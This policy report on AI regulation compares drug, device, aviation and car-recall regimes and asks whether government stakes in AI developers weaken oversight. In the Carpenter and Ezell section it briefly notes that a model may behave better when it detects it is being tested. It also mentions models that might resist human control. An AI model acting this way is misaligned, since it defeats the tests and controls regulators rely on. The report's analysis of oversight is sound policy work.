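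Since the June order, developers have shown signs of both care and secrecy. Anthropic invited outsiders to report jailbreaks, and OpenAI openly linked its August pause to the Hugging Face break-in. But Anthropic left the examples that worried METR out of its public risk report. Companies had reasons to leave out sensitive material long before June, so this omission doesn't show that the order made Anthropic more secretive. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare what each developer published about similar models before and after the order, including the tests its models failed.

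### Making it worthwhile to report

Suppose that the developer in the worked example discovers a serious flaw in a model that is already on sale. If it says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that officials will find out and order a $6 billion recall, so silence has an expected cost of $600 million. If it reports the flaw and officials order the same recall, honesty costs the full $6 billion. The penalty for concealment would have to be more than $54 billion to make reporting the cheaper choice. But if officials respond to a report by accepting a quick repair that costs the developer $500 million, reporting is cheaper without any penalty. (This leaves out lawsuits, which could follow in either case.)

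Lenient treatment also gives developers less reason to prevent flaws. In the example, a developer that expects to lose only $500 million when it reports a flaw goes back to doing no extra testing. If reporting cost it $1.5 billion instead, it would test for about six days, but the penalty for concealment would then have to exceed $9 billion, about six times what GM paid, to make reporting worthwhile. Raising the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 per cent would work just as well, because the expected loss from staying silent would then be $3 billion, twice the cost of reporting.

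A recall law meant to make firms both careful and open should therefore focus largely on detection. It could protect employees and contractors who report dangers, require developers to keep records of serious incidents, and give outside evaluators access to those records. Each of these makes it riskier for a developer to hide a danger without leaving it worse off for reporting one. The law should also start the reporting deadline when staff first see evidence of a serious flaw, and require the developer to record that date. A deadline that starts when managers decide they have a safety problem would repeat the weakness in the rules for cars.

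Officials also need a published way to distinguish minor flaws from serious ones, such as the severity scale that Anthropic and other companies are drafting. Without one, a developer that reports a small weakness can't be sure that the whole model won't be recalled. The seriousness of the flaw should decide whether the model stays on sale. The developer's honesty should affect only the penalty, because reporting a dangerous model promptly doesn't make it safer.

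Who receives the reports also matters. A developer that tells CAISI's testers about a weakness is telling the same department that ordered the June recall. Congress could limit what the testers may pass on, or move them out of that department, as in aviation, where NASA collects pilots' reports. The testers would still have to immediately pass on any report of a flaw that could kill people. For lesser flaws, they could give the developer a fixed time to fix them before telling the officials who can order a recall.

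## Does approval before sale improve safety, and what does it cost?

A company that needs approval before sale must first give the regulator its test results, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for the company to report a flaw. Supporters argue that this makes firms run tests they would otherwise skip. Opponents doubt that the tests prevent much harm, and point to useful products that reach the public late or never. The United States requires approval for new drugs, high-risk medical devices and aircraft, so both sides have decades of evidence to draw on. Most of it concerns delayed or lost products, because researchers can count the new drugs that companies launch each year, but not the people whom a rejected drug would have harmed.

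### The 1962 drug amendments

American drug regulation began with something like a recall power. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. The government started reviewing most new drugs before sale only in the 1930s, according to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). By the 1950s, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but the agency had at most 180 days to refuse it.

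The best-known success of drug approval dates from this period, when the FDA kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. In 1961 and 1962, reports reached the United States that European mothers who had taken the drug were giving birth to children with severe deformities. Some American doctors had still received it for experimental use, which the law barely regulated. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. It also removed the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

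*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated what these amendments cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. He then compared what patients lost from the missing drugs with what they saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

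McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the paper in the same journal. According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, the policy community's reception of such attempts to weigh up drug regulation was "exceedingly chilly". Peltzman's figures warrant caution. His model uses only 15 yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, which he treats as part of a normal cycle that would have reversed. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more careful even without the amendments.

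Peltzman's best answer to these doubts is a comparison with Britain. In 1960 and 1961 the United States got 13 per cent more new drugs than Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it got only about half as many. Thalidomide had harmed British children too, so caution alone doesn't easily explain why the United States fell behind.

As evidence about AI, the paper's main weakness is that it leaves out safety, which Peltzman discussed in a separate study. It also compares strict approval with milder approval rather than with no approval. The leading proposals for AI would not make developers prove that their models are useful, so a safety check on models would be closer to the law before 1962, under which companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year.

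### Deadlines and fees

In 1992 the FDA gained the power to charge drug companies substantial fees, and in exchange it agreed to deadlines for its decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent reviewing new drugs.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) investigated whether these deadlines led the FDA to approve drugs too hastily. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, or left the market. In their first results, 14 per cent of the deadline drugs had one, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

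The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In July 2008 the researchers published a correction, putting the rates at 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved just before the deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

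The corrected rates imply about 13 troubled drugs in the deadline group, compared with about four at a 5 per cent rate. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers probably spend longer on drugs with worrying trial results, which makes approval near the deadline more likely. Those drugs would also be more likely to cause trouble later, whenever they were approved.

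Using more detailed data, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that decisions pile up before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli agree that decisions pile up, but reply that the analysis contains data errors and omits obvious alternative explanations. After correcting these problems, they find the link to safety problems neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist at the time of the 2008 dispute, so both sides had their own work to defend.

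The bunching would probably be more extreme in a 30- or 45-day AI check, since officials would have little time to finish early. A law could let them extend a review once if they gave written reasons, so that they wouldn't have to guess after an unexpected result on day 29. It should also specify whether the developer may release the model if the deadline passes without a decision. Releasing it then would be much riskier for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

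Charging developers fees could help with the shortage of government testers. Less than four days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would cover what the FDA spent on new drug reviews in all of 2008. But drug companies agreed to pay in exchange for faster decisions, and AI developers would want the same. Congress could avoid that trade by setting a fixed levy on all frontier developers and deciding the review timetable separately.

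The AI industry might prefer to run its own regulator. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that companies and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers fund and run much of their own supervision. Such a body could pay testers well, but it would need strong outside oversight because it would be testing its own members.

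### Long trials and quick results

Approval can also change which products companies develop. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this in cancer research in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015). Trials of treatments for late-stage cancer finish sooner than trials of early treatment or prevention, partly because the patients have less time to live. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the application, which companies tend to file before the main trials. A drug that needs three years of trials could therefore have up to 17 years of protected sales, while one that needs 12 years would have only eight.

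Budish and his co-authors found that private investment favours projects with short trials, and that the value of the years of life at stake appears large. They blame short-termism within companies as well as the fixed patent term, so removing the approval requirement would not fully solve the problem. One remedy they examine is letting companies use surrogate end points, which are early signs of whether a treatment works. For example, a regulator might accept a shrinking tumour as evidence instead of waiting to see how long patients survive. Carpenter and Ezell report that the FDA now approves most or all new drugs in some areas of medicine this way.

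Tests of AI models already rely on surrogates. Testers measure whether a model can break into a practice network, because they can't wait to see whether it helps somebody attack a real hospital. This makes a 30-day check possible, but its usefulness depends on how well results on the practice network predict what would happen in a real attack. A short check also encourages developers to concentrate on dangers that show up within a month over slower ones, such as a model that becomes unreliable only after working on its own for weeks.

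### Delays for the first device of its kind

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of medical device to market spent 34 per cent longer, or 7.2 months, in the approval process than later competitors. That implies a wait of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for a later one. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for the first firm.

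Stern estimates that the delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. According to Fierce Biotech's report on the study, this is $6.7 million on top of an average cost of $94 million. The delay seems to discourage smaller companies from being first to market. Private firms with revenue under $500 million accounted for 14 per cent of follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of novel ones.

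Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was. Much of the delay seems to come from uncertainty about what the regulator wants. Stern recommends timely guidance documents and better communication, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

The first AI model to cross a new danger threshold, for instance in biology, would be in a similar position. If it waited 34 per cent longer than 30 days, its developer would lose another ten days, or about $73 million in the worked example. A large developer could easily afford this, but a start-up might prefer to let someone else go first. Developers could lose more if officials haven't decided what evidence they want, a problem Anthropic and OpenAI both faced in June 2026, before the August framework. Guidance documents like those Stern recommends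 would help later pioneers.

### What happened when the rules for devices were relaxed

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) offers some of the best evidence on what approval achieves, because the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device and not for others. The agency sorts devices into three classes. Those in Class III, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs a firm $75 million on average, according to a survey of mostly young companies. For Class II, a firm usually has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which on average costs $24 million and takes ten months. Class I generally requires little more than registering the factory. Rogers compared device types that moved down a class between 1980 and 2015 with similar types that did not.

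| Outcome | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140 to 315% | Modest rise in patents and their quality |
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices | No comparable result | Outpatient procedures using the devices became 32% cheaper |
| Serious adverse events | Small rise, statistically insignificant | Significant fall |

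Rogers attributes the fall in adverse events after the FDA removed the Class II requirements largely to liability. FDA clearance had given many Class II firms a defence against lawsuits, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved mostly among larger firms, which had more to lose in court, while small firms could escape the biggest claims through bankruptcy. Rogers also found no detectable change in safety when the FDA relaxed the rules for a later group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence. This supports the liability explanation, because if removing the review itself made devices safer, safety should have improved in that group too.

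These results don't show that approval is useless for dangerous new products. The FDA chose many of the Class II devices because they had caused relatively few adverse events, and all the device types were well established. Rogers warns that relaxing the rules may raise risk when firms are still discovering how a device can fail.

Frontier models are at that early stage, and the people they harm would often struggle to trace the damage and sue, so neither condition that made deregulation safe for devices holds. An older model with a long record of safe use might reasonably face a lighter check than a new one. Rogers's findings also suggest that passing a government check shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits. Henry and colleagues recommend such protection in some cases, but the approval process they consider draws on more information than a 30-day AI check would.

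### The Boeing 737 MAX

In delegated certification, the regulated firm's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. The FAA relies on this practice because it has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with engines that burned much less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. It told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the new version, the 737 MAX. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have owed $1 million per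 aircraft if those pilots had needed the training.

The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful and let it act at low speeds, so one faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off.

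A House transportation committee investigation published in September 2020 found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the company did not tell the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided on pilot training. Those officials didn't know that MCAS could act at low speeds, and they agreed to leave it out of the training requirements. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022, and prosecutors did not charge the other.

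A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the aircraft, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so, and kept it grounded until November 2020. Officials who had approved the aircraft may have been slow to accept that it was unsafe, which is a reason to give the power to recall an AI model to someone other than the people who approved it.

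In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress addressed some of these problems in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve the people who do delegated work, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with them.

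The Boeing 737 MAX is a single failure in an industry with very few fatal crashes, so it is poor evidence against approval in general. It is more useful as a warning about the private testers and internal teams in current AI proposals. An AI tester paid by the developer should be able to talk to the regulator without the developer's permission, and should keep the job after giving a model a bad result. The developer should also have to report any change that makes a model more capable after the testers have seen it. Otherwise, a developer could add better tools in the last week of a 30-day check and release something quite different from what officials tested, much as Boeing did with MCAS.

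### The debate over an FDA for AI

In 2024, Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell argued for caution about the comparison. They think the power to approve a product can influence a company well beyond that product. A drug company earns more from its newest products than from older ones, so it wants the regulator's good opinion when it submits the next one. This should apply even more strongly to AI developers, which release new models every few months.

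Yet Carpenter and Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI, because the FDA depends on conditions that are mostly absent in AI.

| What approval needs | New drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | A molecule | Weights, safeguards and connected tools can all change after release |
| Identifiable firms | A sponsor applies for each drug | A few companies train the largest models, but many others can modify open-weight ones |
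| Measurable risks | Researchers have decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Testers may not have imagined the most serious harms |
| Visible testing | Hospitals and outside scientists help to run trials | Most testing takes place inside the company |
| Visible development | Selling an unapproved drug widely is difficult to hide | Large training runs use enough computing power for others to notice, but smaller changes may not |

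They thought the most serious obstacles were enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Even a demanding test mostly covers scenarios that people have already thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, American regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

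Carpenter and Ezell did not consider these obstacles permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and they expected regulators to learn a good deal from lighter AI rules and better tests. They also acknowledged that learning slowly is dangerous, because the first catastrophe might be too severe to recover from.

Some of the conditions have improved since then. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* argues that the June 2026 order started to build what a compulsory system would need by telling the government to create a benchmark for dangerous cyber skills. This partly answers the measurement objection for cybersecurity, but there is still no comparable measure of whether a model would resist human control.

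Supporters of approval also argue that fines alone do not motivate large technology companies. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that these companies often treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA can't sell its product. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering approval for frontier AI, but only after the government has taken several preparatory steps.

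Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, joined the supporters of FDA-style approval in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026). He said that convincing the FDA costs a drug company about a billion dollars and that AI should face at least a similar requirement, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). A billion dollars is less than Anthropic earns in a week. The time needed for tests as thorough as drug trials would be a far heavier burden, because a model could be obsolete before the tests ended.

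The Trump administration briefly considered requiring approval before sale. Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, suggested in the spring that the government could vet models "just like an FDA drug". The order that followed made government access to models voluntary, and by July the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was ruling out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

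AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* predicts that compulsory vetting would add little security but significantly harm innovation and competition. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring permission to release an AI model could be an unlawful prior restraint, because models produce speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), however, considers a general approval system constitutional. The answer may depend on what officials test, because a check on whether a model can write working attack code is easier to defend than China's check on models' political answers.

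Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, also opposes drug-style approval, but thinks the informal American system might be worse. Londoño's reasons are that the FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks and that companies can challenge its decisions. Like the Center for American Progress, Londoño wants Congress to limit officials' power by law.

Perhaps the most practical objection is that there may be no stable product to approve. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, and suggests that regulating the company would make more sense than regulating each model. If every weekly update needed a 30-day check, four more would be ready before the first had passed.

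Aviation regulators handle the same problem by giving a modified version of an approved aircraft a lighter review than an entirely new one. An AI regulator could likewise require a full check for a new model and a quick one for most updates. But if new products face long delays, as Stern found with devices, companies have a reason to present them as modest changes. Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. An AI law would therefore need to specify which changes require a full check, rather than letting the developer decide. These could include a large amount of extra training, access to new tools or the removal of a safeguard.

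## Does a government regulate firms it partly owns less strictly?

An official who blocks or recalls a model must be willing to hurt the company that made it, and a government that owned part of that company would share the loss. Supporters of public ownership, such as Sanders, think a shareholding would let the public restrain the firm from inside. Critics think it would give the regulator a reason not to act. When OpenAI's offer of a 5 per cent stake became public, Axios pointed out that the government would acquire a vested interest in decisions about limiting an OpenAI model's release. Scenarica's *The Shareholder's Brake* reports that Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge fears officials would be less willing to enforce safety rules if doing so reduced the value of the government's investment.

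Governments already own all or part of many power plants, carmakers and oil companies that they also regulate. These cases offer some evidence on both claims, although little of it concerns holdings as small as 5 per cent.

### Public and private utilities

The best statistical evidence comes from American power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, expected public bodies to break environmental rules more often than private firms, because a private firm can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a city utility has to persuade politicians to raise the money. They also expected regulators to go easier on public bodies. A fine on a public utility punishes the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and nobody can credibly threaten to close a town's only water supplier. Public bodies also have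 political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, got an exemption from Congress after losing a series of court rulings over its Tellico Dam.

Konisky and Teodoro tested these ideas with federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 larger water utilities from 2010 to 2013. They compared public and private facilities, adjusting for size, earlier violations, local incomes, and differences between states and years.

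| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules during a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of clean-air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Missed water tests or reports | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
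| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence on violations is fairly consistent, but the evidence on leniency depends mostly on fines. Konisky and Teodoro treat the drinking-water result as support for their argument because their data cover nearly every large utility, but a 3 per cent difference would be small even if it were real. When they extended the clean-air comparison to all large polluters, the gap in violations was no longer significant. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky also warned against treating the study as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability.

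The study is limited evidence about AI shareholdings. Local bodies owned 87 per cent of the public power plants and 95 per cent of the public water utilities, while federal and state officials enforced the rules, so in most cases the regulator's own government had no financial stake in the facility. Any leniency probably came from political pressure or the difficulty of punishing a public service, whereas critics of government stakes in AI firms worry about the government's financial interest.

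If a government held a 5 per cent stake, the developer would also still have managers who want profits and can raise money from investors, and private owners would bear most of any fine. The utilities better indicate what might happen if a government owned a developer outright, and perhaps what might happen under Sanders' plan for a half stake in each company.

### General Motors from 2009 to 2013

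General Motors is a closer precedent, because the US government owned part of the company while one of its agencies could order it to recall cars. In the 2009 rescue, the government took about 60 per cent of the new GM, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2009). The government promised to manage the stake in a "hands-off, commercial manner", vote only on core matters such as choosing directors, put no government employees on the board, and sell as soon as practicable.

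The government nevertheless had a conflict of interest, because an expensive recall could have increased its loss on GM. It needed an average of more than $45 a share to recover its $50.2 billion. It sold its shares between late 2010 and December 2013 at prices between $27.50 and $38.32, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*.

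The most direct accusation of favouritism concerned GM's Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in car that the Obama administration had praised. A Volt caught fire at a test site about three weeks after NHTSA, the car safety regulator, crash-tested it in May 2011. NHTSA learned of the fire on 6 June, but the public didn't hear about it until November, from a Bloomberg reporter. House Republicans suggested that an "unnatural relationship" between the administration and GM might explain the delay, according to Bloomberg News' *Volt Delay Shows Unnatural Obama GM Ties, Republicans Say*.

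NHTSA's head, David Strickland, had appeared before a House subcommittee in October without mentioning the fire. He returned in January 2012, when the government still held 26 per cent of GM, and denied under oath that GM or any of his superiors had asked him to keep quiet. The transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Volt Vehicle Fire* (2012), mostly supports him on the investigation itself. NHTSA's engineers crashed more Volts without causing a fire, then damaged battery packs until one burned. The agency opened a formal investigation the next day, although it rarely does so without an incident on the road and had found no report of a Volt burning after a real crash.

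The five months of silence are harder to judge. Strickland said NHTSA routinely keeps its preliminary work confidential, so it might also have kept quiet about a Ford. But the Transportation Secretary declared the Volt safe on 6 December, more than six weeks before the investigators finished, which made the agency look less independent.

An Associated Press analysis in The Vindicator, *NHTSA missed Cobalt clues*, found that NHTSA had evidence of GM's faulty ignition switch in 2005. The agency declined to open an investigation in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, and again in 2010, when the government was the largest shareholder. These dates count against public ownership as the explanation, though critics later asked whether it had also made NHTSA overlook the defect, as Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported. In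 testimony that the Senate Commerce Committee published, the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed poor data and analysis, and screeners without the right training.

NHTSA's staff did not sound especially friendly to GM either. In July 2013 the head of its defects office, Frank Borris, complained to the company that people saw it as "slow to communicate, slow to act", the Daily Herald reported. He added that GM required extra effort that some of its peers did not.

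GM is usually compared with Toyota. The Fiscal Times' *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014) accused the administration of cracking down on Toyota while leaving GM alone. NHTSA fined Toyota $48.8 million in 2010 for reporting defects late, and GM's $35 million fine came only in 2014, after the government had sold its shares. However, Toyota's problem with unintended acceleration was already front-page news in 2010, while GM was still hiding what it knew about its own defect. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would compare complaints and investigations at GM and Chrysler with those at Ford and Toyota before, during and after the years of government ownership.

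Government ownership can damage trust in regulation even if officials behave properly. In a poll reported by The Truth About Cars (*Poll*), 48 per cent of respondents thought that the government's stakes in GM and Chrysler gave it a conflict of interest in regulating other carmakers, but only 25 per cent thought officials had criticised Toyota to help GM. A government that owned part of OpenAI and then recalled an Anthropic model would face the same suspicion, even if it had good evidence for the recall.

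GM is also weak evidence that a government shareholder can restrain a firm from the inside. GM delayed reporting the ignition defect for 20 months, most of them while it was publicly owned, and nothing made public suggests that the Treasury knew. The Treasury had promised not to interfere, so it had little reason to ask about ignition switches.

### Volkswagen, U.S. Steel and China's internet companies

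Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen has its headquarters, is a much more active owner. It holds 20 per cent of the votes with about 12 per cent of the capital, and two of its ministers sit on the 20-member supervisory board. Important decisions need more than 80 per cent of the votes, so the state can block them.

These rights did not prevent the diesel scandal. Volkswagen sold about 11 million vehicles with software that could detect a laboratory emissions test and reduce emissions only during the test. University researchers in West Virginia measured much higher emissions on the road, and American regulators exposed the fraud in September 2015. The state's board members could veto a factory closure, but they had no particular means of finding out what the engine software did. A public director at an AI developer might also not know how a model behaved in training unless they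 had technical staff and a right to see the results.

After the emissions scandal, Stephan Weil, Lower Saxony's premier and one of the two ministers on Volkswagen's board, let the company check a speech about the scandal before he gave it in October 2015, saying he wanted to avoid legal and factual mistakes. Yet in 2018 prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1 billion. The state received the whole fine and, as the owner of 12 per cent of the capital, bore roughly €120 million of the cost. A government that keeps the money from fines therefore has no financial reason to avoid fining a company it partly owns. Recalls are different because they reduce the company's value without bringing the government any revenue.

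The U.S. government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share pays nothing, but it lets the president stop the company from closing certain plants, transferring jobs abroad, cutting promised investment or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh. That September the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Lutnick told its chief executive that the administration would use its veto.

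This shows that a golden share can stop a decision quickly. But the president used it to protect jobs, and Lower Saxony tends to do the same at Volkswagen. Neither case suggests that politicians would use such a veto mainly for safety. At an AI developer, a president might use one to keep a data centre open or to stop the company from refusing military work.

It is less clear whether the golden share has made regulators more lenient towards U.S. Steel. In November 2025 Trump gave coke plants, which make fuel for steelmaking, two more years to meet an air-pollution rule. U.S. Steel benefited, but so did its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, in which the government has no golden share. The evidence from the government's stake in Intel is also inconclusive so far. Antitrust officials cleared Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel in December 2025, which benefited the government as a shareholder,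 but Nvidia was buying only about 4 per cent of the company and might well have got clearance without the government's stake.

A broader finding suggests that governments protect companies in which they keep shares. The Mercatus Center's *The U.S. Government as Control Shareholder of the Financial* cites Bortolotti and Faccio's finding that privatised industries were twice as likely to need and get bailouts or subsidies if the government had kept shares in them, including golden shares. But governments probably keep shares in the industries they would rescue anyway, so the shares may not be the cause.

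China has gone furthest in combining the roles of shareholder and regulator. In 2021 state investors, including a fund linked to the country's internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. A board seat lets officials hear about plans early and object before a product is released, which is roughly what supporters of a check inside the company want. The seat's effect is hard to separate from that of regulation, because the regulator could already fine these companies, censor their content and have their apps removed. The Alibaba purchase also came as Beijing was easing its campaign against technology companies.

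Some evidence from China suggests that a state owner can improve compliance by holding managers accountable for violations. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (2025) found that an accountability system for executives reduced environmental violations at state-owned firms. The system worked best where supervision was weak, for instance in regions with inefficient courts, and where executives owned few shares. But the state controls these firms and can discipline their managers in ways a 5 per cent shareholder cannot.

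### Norway's division of roles

Norway owns 67 per cent of its main oil company, Equinor (formerly Statoil), so it has far more to lose from strict regulation than a 5 per cent holder would. It deals with this by having the company produce oil, a ministry set policy, and separate agencies regulate all operators, including Equinor. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, similarly recommends a clear separation between the state's roles as owner and market regulator in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises.

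*The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* says the arrangement has given Norway useful checks and balances and helped to minimise conflicts of interest. A study by Thurber and Istad describes a less orderly history, which PESD, Stanford University's energy research programme, summarises as "messy and political". PESD adds that the system was still able to curb Statoil's excesses at a few key moments.

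Norway has also kept changing the arrangement. The petroleum ministry used to manage the state's Equinor shares while ruling on cases and complaints about the oil industry. Members of parliament objected to the conflict of interest, and the government agreed to move the shares, according to EnergyWatch's *Norwegian state relegates Equinor ownership*. The trade ministry now manages them, according to Norsk Petroleum's *State organisation of petroleum activities*.

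The offshore safety regulator became a separate agency in 2004 and reported to the ministry responsible for labour, according to Havtil's *Our history*. In May 2023 the government transferred it to the oil and energy minister, according to a press release quoted by Bud's Offshore Energy. The minister in charge of oil production is therefore now also responsible for safety, but no longer for the shares.

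In 2021 the regulator ordered Equinor, which is majority state-owned, to deal with safety problems at a platform and a floating production vessel, according to Offshore. Enforcement against a majority state-owned company is therefore possible, but it is unclear from these orders whether a private operator would have received them sooner.

Norway did less well as an owner. After Equinor suffered huge losses in the United States and a string of accidents and leaks, NewsInEnglish.no's *Oil ministry scolded over Equinor* reported the auditor general's finding that the oil ministry had not demanded enough information about the company's troubled foreign operations. A government with a 5 per cent stake in a company could probably make the same mistake, since Norway made it with 67 per cent.

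Other countries can't simply copy the Norwegian model. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011) compared ten oil-producing countries and found that separating the roles was not necessary for a successful oil sector, according to PESD's *Thurber, Hults, Heller publish "Norwegian Model" study in Energy Policy*. Separation worked in countries with capable institutions and strong political competition. Angola built a productive industry with almost no separation, as *Oil and Governance* (2011) notes. Countries such as Nigeria, with lively political competition but weak institutions, had the most difficulty because no single leader could control the whole sector and separate agencies were hard to make work.

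These studies assess how well countries developed their oil, so Angola's success doesn't show whether its regulator prevented accidents. But they suggest a problem for American AI policy, because the United States has plenty of political competition and many strong agencies but few government staff who can test a frontier model. A separate AI regulator without enough testers would have to rely on what developers said about their own models, whether or not the government owned shares in those companies.

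### What a recall would cost a government shareholder

Scenarica imagines a safety agency holding back a model for six months, which reduces the developer's value by 10 per cent. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the loss would be $85.2 billion. A recall that caused the same fall in value would cost the owner of a 5 per cent stake about $4.3 billion, or $13 for each person in the United States.

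The government already has a similar interest through taxes. A company's value reflects its after-tax profits, so if the whole $85.2 billion represented lost profits, the company would have lost about $108 billion before tax. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the government would lose about $23 billion in revenue, more than five times its loss on the shares. This weakens scenarica's claim that taxing AI companies would preserve the regulator's independence while owning them would not. But the tax loss would be spread over many years and would not be visible in a daily share price, whereas a fall in the value of a public fund would be reported the same day, perhaps with the responsible official named.

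The conflict of interest is much smaller for pre-release checks than for recalls. In the worked example, a government with a 5 per cent stake loses $300 million if it orders a $6 billion recall, but only about $11 million if it makes the developer wait 30 days. A government that owned shares would therefore find it easier to delay a model than to recall one. It might also approve a doubtful model and then find reasons to leave it on sale. A government that takes shares has a stronger reason to test thoroughly before release, because it may be reluctant to correct a mistake later.

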